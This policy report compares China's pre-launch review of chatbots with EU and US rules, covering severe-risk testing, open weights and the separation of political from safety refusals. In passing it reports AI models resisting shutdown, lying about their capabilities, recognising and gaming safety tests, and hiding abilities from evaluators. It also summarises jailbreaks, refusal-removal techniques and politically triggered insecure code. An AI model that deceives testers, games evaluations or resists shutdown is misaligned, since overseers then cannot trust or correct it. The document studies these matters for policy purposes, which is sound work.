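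The emergency guidelines come closest to practical instructions. TC260 uses ten categories of incident from an existing national standard, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, and four levels of severity. It recommends automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A company should prepare for incidents, watch for early signs, respond, and then review its response. This is useful once something has visibly gone wrong, but a model that conceals a dangerous ability during a test may not count as an incident, because it has not yet damaged anything.

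Zhang and colleagues write that Chinese regulations already require companies to assess services before launch and report incidents, but that these duties mainly concern content and ordinary security. They propose that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a "frontier safety policy", in which a company says in advance which abilities it will test for, what result would count as dangerous and how it will respond. They compare their proposal to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. The proposal suggests that Chinese law does not already require these measures.

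The CAC's power over services is also not enough to stop every dangerous system. Officials can suspend a chatbot that breaks the rules, but that doesn't stop the developer from running the model on its own network or other people from running weights they have downloaded. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, wants the law to let the State Council temporarily halt the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reports that he would add strict conditions to prevent abuse of this power.

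Zhou led one of two groups of scholars that have written model AI laws, and he considers the present rules fragmented and poorly enforced. He concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law. The government says it is speeding up work on one, but the law may not include the emergency power Zhou proposed.

### What developers promise and publish

Companies have no legal duty to test for severe risks, so such testing is voluntary. The seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan* promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including with red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The pledge also covered alignment checks, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

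Under an updated pledge in July 2025, companies were asked to look harder at the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the first pledge signed the second. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither pledge specifies which abilities a company must test or what result should stop a release, so a company could keep its promise with a fairly superficial test.

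Also in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI published a more precise framework, with two thresholds for each severe risk. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protection and oversight. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or keep the model from the public. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread.

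The framework is meant as an example for other developers, who do not have to adopt it. Some of its suggested tests are indirect. For biology, Zhang and colleagues mention two sets of questions, WMDP-Bio on hazardous knowledge and LAB-Bench on laboratory research. A high score is a warning sign, but it does not show that a beginner could do the practical work with the model's help. A low score is not fully reassuring if the model has learned to recognise tests.

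DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. This seems typical, since only about one in a hundred of the models SemiAnalysis counted had a published safety result at launch. That figure exaggerates the problem if many of the models were small variants of one release, because a developer might reasonably test only the largest version.

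Even so, the silence is a particular problem for severe risks. If a company hides how often its chatbot refuses political questions, outsiders can find out by asking them. They would have a much harder time finding out whether a model can help make a pathogen, because the test needs specialists and some of the results are dangerous to publish. A developer could disclose which dangers it tested for and whether the model crossed a threshold without helping attackers.

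### How Chinese models handle requests for attacks

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has published the most detailed figures from a Chinese institution. In November 2025 it released tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The tests covered both faulty code and help with malicious software, and CAICT gave each model an overall risk rating.

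| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The models did worst when testers described in words the code they wanted. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real damage without changes. When testers used more advanced prompt manipulation, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. They resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

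Those rates are far below the 95 per cent refusal rate that the 2025 standard requires for forbidden questions. The two tests used different questions, and the standard does not require testers to try to manipulate the model, so a model could do badly on CAICT's test and still meet the standard. CAICT's results are direct evidence that a Chinese developer can publish a model that fairly readily helps with cyberattacks. They do not show whether Chinese models are worse than American ones, because CAICT tested only Chinese models.

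A model can write working code and still fail to carry out an attack. Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners tested seven advanced models on PACEbench, a set of simulated attacks on networks with several computers and real defences. The models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that current models did not pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

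That conclusion dates from late 2025 and is no longer safe to rely on. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes it as matching the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Framework 3.0 also reports that models have completed multi-step attacks in simulations, which suggests that PACEbench's results soon became outdated.

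CAICT's judgment of loss of control may have become outdated just as quickly. In the same November report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the risk extremely serious but unlikely in the near future. Ten months later, TC260 described models that had resisted shutdown. The two bodies may still agree about the most extreme scenarios, since a model that disables a shutdown script in a test is still far from taking power from humans.

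Chinese models have shown several of the behaviours TC260 lists. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), another Reuters report, describes a case this year in which agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI lied about their own capabilities. Evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to notice that it is being tested, rose in Chinese models from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) cites DeepSeek's V4 Pro, whose reasoning described a scenario as probably fictional.

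A good test result is harder to trust if the model detected that it was being tested, even though detection does not prove that the model changed its behaviour because of the test. This is also a problem for the CAC, because its whole review depends on asking a model questions and judging the answers.

Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons get much less attention in the public results. CAICT did not discuss them in its November report, which surprised Concordia because the academy's president had spoken publicly about their importance. That month the central government warned in a white paper on arms control that AI was increasing the dangers of chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but it did not mention AI in the sections on biological and nuclear weapons. CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise severe risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus on whether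 a model complies with domestic law, policy and values.

### Could the existing review cover severe risks?

*China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Compliance Week, 2026) argues for extending the review. A "Mythos moment" would come when a Chinese company builds a model equal to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The argument is that China already has officials who examine models before the public can use them, and these officials would only have to examine them for something else.

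This works if the CAC has the legal power to block a model because of its abilities, enough access to discover those abilities, and people who can run the tests. The dangerous models must also reach the review.

#### Legal power

The CAC can already hold up a filing until it is satisfied with a model. Article 4 of the Interim Measures bars content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, which officials could easily interpret to include instructions for attacking a power grid. The filing duty comes from departmental rules, so the CAC and its partner ministries could extend it to cover severe risks without waiting for the legislature. In one of three fictional scenarios in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the CAC takes a similar step and requires companies to report every major update and assess its potential for catastrophic cyberattack.

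The main legal objection is that the power takes effect too late. A company needs a filing when it offers a service to the mainland public, but a model can cause severe harm before then. The break-ins that TC260 describes happened during testing. A thief could also steal the weights of an unreleased model, or an employee could misuse it. To cover these cases, the state would have to replace or supplement the public-opinion clause with a trigger based on ability, such as the computing power used in training. It has proposed such a threshold for exports in Announcement No. 48, so at least two ministries evidently find the idea acceptable.

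Relying on a broad reading of Article 4 would also leave developers unsure which abilities could block a launch, and it would let officials call any refusal a matter of national security. Zhou's wish for an explicit power with strict conditions seems justified, though an official who values flexibility might prefer the vagueness.

#### Access to the model

Applicants already give officials working accounts, some with the outer filter switched off, and information about their training data. A tester could already use the unfiltered accounts to ask for attack code. This routine is the strongest part of the argument, and few regulators elsewhere have one like it to build on.

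But a chat account mainly shows which answers a model will give. A test of dangerous abilities has to find the most the model can do, which may require giving it software tools, letting it work for hours and repeating the same task many times. Ideally, testers would also have a version without trained refusals, because otherwise they can't tell whether a model that declines to design an attack lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse. Developers would be reluctant to hand over such a version, since it would be a trade secret and dangerous if leaked.

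The problem is worse if a model hides its abilities from evaluators. Officials could look for signs of this in its written reasoning or compare its behaviour in obvious and disguised tests, but neither method is certain to work. They would also need continued access after launch, when a developer can give a chatbot new tools that make harmless skills dangerous.

#### Expertise

China has people who can do this work. CAICT has tested coding models, Shanghai AI Laboratory has built more realistic cyberattack tests, and the CAC already brings in outside experts for its central review. The CAC would not need to hire its own biologists if it could call on institutes that employ them.

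Chinese officials admit that routine testing is not yet good enough. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division of the CAC's data and technical support centre, told state television that China urgently needs professionals to regularly test safety guardrails and check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. CAICT wrote in the preface to a January 2026 report that AI safety was becoming harder to test and that older management methods suited it poorly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the science of measurement is not yet good enough anywhere, so a Chinese agency could not copy a finished method from abroad.

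There is also a conflict of interest because, as ChinaTalk notes, everyone with the technical knowledge to brief the government has a stake in the AI race. A researcher whose institute depends on a successful national industry may hesitate to say that the country's best model is too dangerous to release. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies says version 3.0 combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and official spot checks. This could help if the outside checkers do not depend on the companies for business. At present, companies rarely hire outside testers even for the content tests.

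Adding questions about weapons to the existing question banks would not be enough, because the pass marks suit a different kind of harm. A model that refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests meets the standard. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 14 times has about a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

Even a perfect score would not rule out dangerous answers. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would still refuse all 300 questions in a sample about one time in twenty. A user who kept trying would have a better than even chance of success after about 70 attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, and one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. The calculation still shows why testers of severe risks need to search for the worst answer a model can give instead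 of reporting an average.

#### Open weights

Most large Chinese developers want to offer a public service in China, so officials could in theory test their open-weight models during the filing for that service. The commerce ministry's new export registration gives the state another chance to ask questions.

However, a developer can upload the weights without waiting for the filing, which is then too late to prevent their release. According to ChinaTalk, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 apparently without close official scrutiny, and the government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological abilities. This is based only on what outsiders can see. ChinaTalk also says that developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators and would probably seek quiet approval for a model they knew to be exceptional.

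TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that people can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of an open model and that its developer can't repair every copy. A review would therefore have to assess the model with its refusals removed. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, has warned that models altered in this way make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological material.

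The interviewer in the 华侨网 interview says that Version 3.0 sets red lines for downloading and using open models. These limits may influence companies in China, but someone abroad who wants to misuse a downloaded model has no reason to obey them.

Strict review before publication would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models had been less useful. A reviewer would have to weigh that benefit against the help the same model gives attackers. The case for holding back a model that helps with cyberattacks is debatable, since defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses, but the case is much stronger for a model that substantially helps with biological weapons.

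#### Willingness to use the power

Even with all these pieces in place, Beijing would have to be willing to delay a valuable Chinese model, and it has growing reason to do so. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese open-weight model with the same abilities would pose much the same threat, and criminals could run it without permission. In July, Xi also told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

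ChinaTalk's four contributors disagree about what would follow. Three thought a staged release, starting with ministries and trusted companies, was the most likely outcome or tied for most likely. The fourth thought the state would most likely keep the model for itself. When the government tests models for dangerous abilities, it also learns which one would make the best weapon. Withholding that model after a review could reduce the danger from public use, but the security services could then use it to attack other countries.

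Coverage of open weights is the furthest from being met of the conditions the argument depends on. The CAC could use its present accounts and outside experts to begin testing whether chatbots help with cyberattacks, and this would probably catch some careless developers. It would do little about a capable model that a company uploads on the day it finishes training. To stop such a release, officials would need a rule that applies before publication, whether or not the company plans to offer a service to the Chinese public.

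## How the Chinese system differs from European and American rules

China reviews chatbots before the public can use them but has no specific test for severe risks. The European Union and California require developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks, but they don't approve chatbots before release. The US federal government has no licensing law for AI, yet in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to switch off two models that were already on sale.

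| | China | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | A public service that could influence opinion | Mainly the use; for the most powerful models, 10²⁵ training operations | 10²⁶ training operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Who tests | The company, then officials | Mostly the company; the European Commission can test powerful models | The company | The company, and officials if it agrees |
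| Can the state stop a launch? | Yes, by withholding the filing | No advance approval, but it can restrict or recall a model | No | Not through a licence, but officials have used export controls and requests |
| What is published | Filed services and the 2025 standard | A summary of each general-purpose model's training data | The company's safety plan and a report on each new model | Neither the threshold nor the review framework |
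| Who can appeal | The filing rules provide no appeal | Companies, in the EU courts; anyone can complain about an AI system | Companies can fight a penalty in court | The order creates no rights, but companies can challenge some actions |

### Audience, use, computing power or ability

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices and sets heavy duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

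The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models already apply. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code explains these duties and lists cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control among the risks to assess.

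California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold ten times higher than the EU AI Act's. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and normally report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't block a model's release.

SB 53 may not survive in its present form. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes a presidential order meant to override or penalise state AI rules, and Pillsbury (2026), another firm, reports a draft federal bill that would temporarily displace some of them. Congress has moved slowly, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

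Computing power is easy to measure and a developer knows it in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger. If a better training method produces the same hacking ability with half the operations, a model can fall below California's threshold without being any safer. The federal government instead uses a model's ability as the trigger, which is better in principle, but a developer has to test a model to know whether it qualifies, and the federal threshold is secret.

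### How voluntary is the American review?

The federal review is formally voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing.

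Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

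Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its complaint about procedure is stronger, because a company can't correct a fault or contest a decision that officials don't explain. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe launches, under a transparent process set out in law.

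On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

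The Center, a left-leaning think tank that opposes many of the administration's policies, argues that such steps amount to licensing. But the order leaves developers legally free to refuse a review, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a September pledge on audits and internal controls as a continuation of self-regulation. Still, a company that had watched Anthropic lose two products overnight would be unwise to launch a model with strong hacking abilities over official objections. The review probably works as a licence for a handful of developers, although two episodes in one month are limited evidence.

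Officials in both China and the United States have done more than the published rules suggest. The CAC turned a registration duty into a licence, and the US government combined a voluntary review with export controls. But the CAC's procedure is now routine, while American developers have much less information about what to expect.

China publishes more about its tests than the United States does, including the 31 risks and the pass marks. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House showed its finished framework to selected companies in August and had no plans to release it. A lawsuit against federal agencies followed, as *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions*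 (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Some secrecy makes sense, since a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, which leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, check the assessments.

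The voluntary design has practical weaknesses too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It adds that government systems that collect sensitive details about models give hackers a new target. The Brennan Center reports that one of the agencies involved, which protects civilian networks, has lost a third of its staff.

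American companies have a better chance in court against their government than Chinese companies do. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to win such a ruling against the CAC. However, an export-control order is harder to challenge than the Pentagon's label because the statute behind it exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review.

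### A study chatbot in the four systems

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model into a study chatbot. It has no unusual abilities, but it answers history questions frankly, including ones about the Tiananmen crackdown.

In China, the start-up needs a full filing because it has changed the model's parameters. Officials would test the chatbot and almost certainly block its launch until it declined such questions or gave the official account.

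In the EU, the start-up can launch its chatbot without prior approval. It must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and modest fine-tuning doesn't make the start-up responsible for the underlying model's systemic risks. If schools used the chatbot to mark exams, that use would be classed as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk uses don't start until December 2027.

SB 53 doesn't apply to a developer this small that uses someone else's model. A separate California law on companion chatbots might apply if students began confiding in the chatbot. Executive Order 14409 is irrelevant because the chatbot is no better at hacking than its competitors.

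Only China would stop this launch, and it would do so for political reasons. Its pre-launch review could also catch a version that insulted ethnic minorities or leaked personal information. European and American authorities would mostly learn of those faults after launch, from complaints or lawsuits.

### A powerful model for cybersecurity work

Suppose a large developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes code to exploit them. The company first uses the model in-house, then sells it to selected security firms, and finally makes it available to everyone.

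China requires no generative AI filing while a model is still in-house. The EU requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, but most other duties begin when the model goes on the market. California, unusually, covers internal use directly. A large developer must send the emergency office summaries of how it assessed catastrophic risk from that use, but the office can't order the developer to stop. Federal officials can test the model if the developer agrees.

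Selling the model to security firms counts as putting it on the EU market, so the developer must already have tested it and reduced the risks. California requires a public report. The US federal review is meant to happen just before the sale. In China, the sale would generally need no filing if the customers kept the model for their own staff.

The CAC would review the model only at its public launch. The model could pass if it handled political questions correctly, because none of the published tests covers attack code. An official might still notice the danger and block it. Even if the CAC approved the model for the Chinese public, China's draft export controls could stop its sale to a foreign customer, such as a bank in Singapore, that wanted to run it on its own servers.

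The EU wouldn't require approval before launch, but the Commission could later demand stronger safeguards or order a recall. California could penalise the developer only for breaking the state's reporting rules. US federal officials would be the most likely to stop this model, either by asking for a limited release, as with GPT-5.6, or by ordering a suspension, as with Fable 5. Whether they did would depend heavily on who was in office and what they happened to learn.

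### Is the Chinese system "non-Western"?

No EU or American authority checks a chatbot's politics before its release, but Western governments also restrict what AI may produce. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent, had begun to apply. A 2025 American law makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

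China and Europe share several controls with no obvious political aim. Both require labels on synthetic media, and both require large platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on a user's personal profile. But China's hidden label helps officials trace who made the content, while the European label only has to show that the content is artificial.

The American government also takes a political interest in models' answers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 order that stops federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The order governs federal purchasing, so a company can still sell a model the president dislikes to everyone else. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition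 of release, but it gives no example of this happening.

Models from many countries also avoid some political subjects. Noels and colleagues collected 156,486 responses about political figures from American, Chinese, Russian and other models. About 3.3 per cent were refusals, and some models refused much more often when the politician came from the developer's own country. A refusal by an American model may reflect its developer's caution. In China, the state tests for such refusals and can keep a model from being released if it lacks them.

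China differs from other countries in requiring a political content test before launch. "Non-Western" is a poor name for this approach, because other non-Western governments have made quite different choices. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and sets no penalties. South Korea's, in force since January 2026, combines labelling rules with safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Vietnam is the strongest counterexample because a Communist Party governs it too, yet its AI law, which took effect in March 2026, sorts systems by risk, much as the EU does.

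### Has any country copied the filing?

There is no well-documented case of another government adopting the Chinese filing procedure, but one could have done so with hardly any published rules. The CAC itself ran the procedure that way for some time.

In March 2024, India's IT ministry told platforms to get approval before offering untested or unreliable models to Indian users, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later. The requirement resembled the Chinese filing, though nothing in the public record shows that Indian officials took it from China. American officials had a domestic model. Tech Policy Press reports that some of them described their early plans as an "FDA for AI", after the U.S. agency that approves medicines.

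The best evidence of borrowing is of China borrowing from the United States. In Sheehan's account of the algorithm registry, an expert pointed the CAC to New York City's directory. A weaker clue is the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which appeared in President Biden's 2023 AI order, then in SB 53 and, in October 2026, in China's draft export controls. Chinese drafters may have taken it from the Americans, or they may have picked a round number that the whole industry already used. Settling the question would require drafting papers or an adviser's account.

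China's filing system could also become more like the EU's without China copying it. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering reserving the full procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models. In August 2024, the CAC's director spoke of improving the "classification and grading" of risks.

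## Whether safety controls can be separated from political controls

Limiting the full filing to high-risk models, as the CAC has reportedly considered, would improve safety only if reviewers judged risk by the damage a model could do. They now seem to check mostly for forbidden content. Two imaginary services show the difference: a coding assistant that recites the official position on Taiwan but writes working attack code for anyone who asks, and the study chatbot from the comparison with Europe and America, which has no dangerous skills but is frank about the Tiananmen crackdown.

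A rule that stops the coding assistant limits danger, and a rule that stops the study chatbot enforces political conformity.

### The obedient coding assistant and the frank study chatbot

| Mechanism | Would it stop the coding assistant? | Would it stop the study chatbot? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | No, officials must accept complete papers | No, for the same reason | Both, but only by giving officials information |
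| Testing before launch | Only if an official thought to ask for attack code | Almost certainly | Both, mainly conformity |
| Filtering of training data | No, ordinary programming text passes | Sometimes, if too much of its data is forbidden | Both |
| Refusal tests | Not with the minimum set of questions | Probably, once officials ask their own questions | Both, mainly conformity |
| Labelling | No | No, if it labels its answers | Both, mainly limits danger |
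| Rules for minors | No | No, though separate political bans apply to companion chatbots | Limits danger |
| Severe-risk guidance | No, because nobody has to follow it | No | Limits danger, if companies follow it |

None of the seven would reliably stop the coding assistant, while testing before launch would almost certainly stop the study chatbot.

How well the binding rules protect people depends partly on the kind of danger, because the rules limit many ordinary harms but leave a gap for severe ones. A companion app that offered a 12-year-old a virtual girlfriend would break the rules for minors, and a chatbot that insulted ethnic minorities or revealed home addresses could fail the content tests. Labels make a faked video less convincing, although they also help police find whoever made a satirical one.

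Some controls are hard to classify as either safety or political. Suppose a filter stops a chatbot from repeating a rumour that a provincial bank is about to fail. This could prevent a needless run on the bank if the rumour is false, but if it is true, the filter protects the officials who supervised the bank badly and hides the danger from depositors. Nobody can tell which is happening unless someone is free to check the facts.

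### Removing the political items from the rules

Most of the 2025 standard would work without its openly political items. Two of the 31 risks are almost entirely political as written: inciting subversion, and inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. A ban on inciting violence would cover the parts of them that a state without political censorship would want to keep. Both could be deleted without changing the other 29 risks, the bank of 2,000 test questions, the sampling methods or the pass marks. The drafters have already made cuts like this, for instance when they dropped the duty to steer models towards "positive" content.

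Three other entries would need rewriting. One combines danger to national security with harm to the national image. The security half could become a list of acts, such as revealing military secrets or helping someone attack a power grid. The image half can't be rewritten this way, because a statement can harm a country's image without being false or injuring anyone, as an accurate answer about lead poisoning in Shaanxi would.

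The entry on "false and harmful information" could be kept if the standard named the harms, such as fraud, fake evacuation orders and dangerous medical advice. The final entry in the group covers anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. Keeping it would restore the political limits, because China's Criminal Law punishes inciting subversion and insulting heroes and martyrs.

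TC260 couldn't separate safety controls from political controls by editing its own standard, because companies would still have to obey Article 4 of the Interim Measures and the laws above it. Separating them would also require replacing the public-opinion clause, which makes influence over the public the reason for review.

Officials could also interpret the remaining entries broadly. If they treated academic research and public artwork as possible terrorism, as one set of sample test questions does, they could block much of the same political material under that heading. A workable separation would need narrow definitions and someone outside the CAC who could overrule a bad interpretation, which would be harder to achieve than the legal drafting.

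### Removing political refusals from a model

A request for help with a dangerous act is usually about equally dangerous whichever country it mentions. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to find political limits in ten models. They gave each model the same political request about China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China.

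The researchers also varied whether a request expressed an opinion or would help people organise, and whether it favoured the government or opposed it. Chinese models more often refused to help with organising, even for peaceful events in support of the government. They also refused some requests for criticism that would not help anyone organise, although they could tell criticism from help with organising when asked. A developer could therefore allow criticism and block only help with organising, without first teaching the model the difference.

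Swapping the country name is a practical way for a reviewer to separate political refusals from safety refusals, but it would miss some cases. For example, a model might treat the names of all authoritarian countries as sensitive, or recite official positions instead of refusing.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, are less optimistic about telling safety controls from political ones. They took politically sensitive prompts, extracted the topic of each and asked seven models whether they could answer questions about it. They counted refusals of these much milder questions as censorship, and found some in most of the models. But a model with overcautious safety training might also refuse a harmless question about bombings, so their method probably counts some safety refusals as political censorship.

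Researchers have also tried removing the political refusals and checking what else changed. The clearest results come from *Refusal Steering* (2025), by García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus of the company Multiverse Computing. They altered three of Alibaba's Qwen models to answer sensitive questions about Chinese politics, then gave the models 100 harmful requests that any model should refuse.

| Qwen model | Political questions refused, before and after | Harmful requests refused, before and after |
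|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion parameters, with reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion parameters, without reasoning | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

In the largest model, most of the political refusals disappeared and the safety refusals stayed. The model still refused 24 per cent of the political prompts, but García-Ferrero and colleagues regard this as full removal because some of those prompts incite insurrection or other serious crimes. The smaller models also lost many of their safety refusals. The researchers think only large models represent the two kinds of refusal separately.

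The 80-billion-parameter result is the best of eight attempts on that model. After the other seven, the model refused only 81 to 92 per cent of harmful requests, so a careless attempt can seriously weaken its safety controls. The best attempt also lowered the model's score on an engineering test from 77 to 68 per cent. The 100 harmful requests were direct and covered subjects such as fraud and disinformation, so a model that refuses them might still comply with a persistent attacker or help a biologist with a pathogen.

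Other work suggests that safety controls and political controls can be separated. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a distinct internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in Qwen3 and in a DeepSeek-R1 model. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), published by the security company Hirundo, reports on 17 small models, all built on Qwen, that decide which requests a larger AI system may handle. Many rated a request as more worthy of restriction just because it concerned China. Hirundo reduced this bias by 46 to 82 per cent, and the models still blocked harmful requests. Hirundo made these measurements itself and promotes the repaired models, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

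A government that can adjust political refusals separately can also choose to keep or increase them. García-Ferrero and colleagues used the same technique in the opposite direction to raise one model's refusals of questions about world politics from 25 to 72 per cent, with a modest increase in other refusals. When they tried to reach 100 per cent, the model also refused most ordinary requests. *Position* (2026) argues that the alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI follow human intentions, is unintentionally building a censor's toolkit.

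Political training may also weaken safety in ways that a count of refusals misses. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines Chinese models that have learned facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, but refuse to give them, change the subject or state falsehoods. TC260's own framework lists deception among the signs that a model is getting out of control. If a model is trained to mislead users about Tiananmen, it is hard to be sure that it will always be honest with safety testers, though nobody has shown that such training leads models to deceive testers.

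Political strictness also doesn't seem to make a model harder to manipulate. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to manipulate.

### Insecure code for politically sensitive clients

If political training makes a model write worse software for some people, the political controls themselves create a danger. Three companies have reported signs of this.

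*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes the first test. CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek's R1 and varied one line that said who the code was for. When no client was named, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's filters, so these refusals come from the model itself.

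The figure for Tibet is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings and collected 250 answers for each. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3 out of 100 comparisons, so a few such gaps would be likely among 120 comparisons even if the client made no difference. CrowdStrike has stronger evidence for its broader finding that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. Another language model judged the code, and its judgments matched a human's in 91 per cent of the 85 cases CrowdStrike checked. Random errors in those judgments would not create a gap, but political words in the code might also have affected them.

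A second test comes from Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that sells cybersecurity services to the US government. Its *What's in America's Code?* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130 per cent more vulnerabilities when the user seemed to work for a US federal agency. MiniMax's model produced 20 per cent more and DeepSeek's 5 per cent more, while Kimi showed no change. Anthropic's Claude produced 18 per cent fewer.

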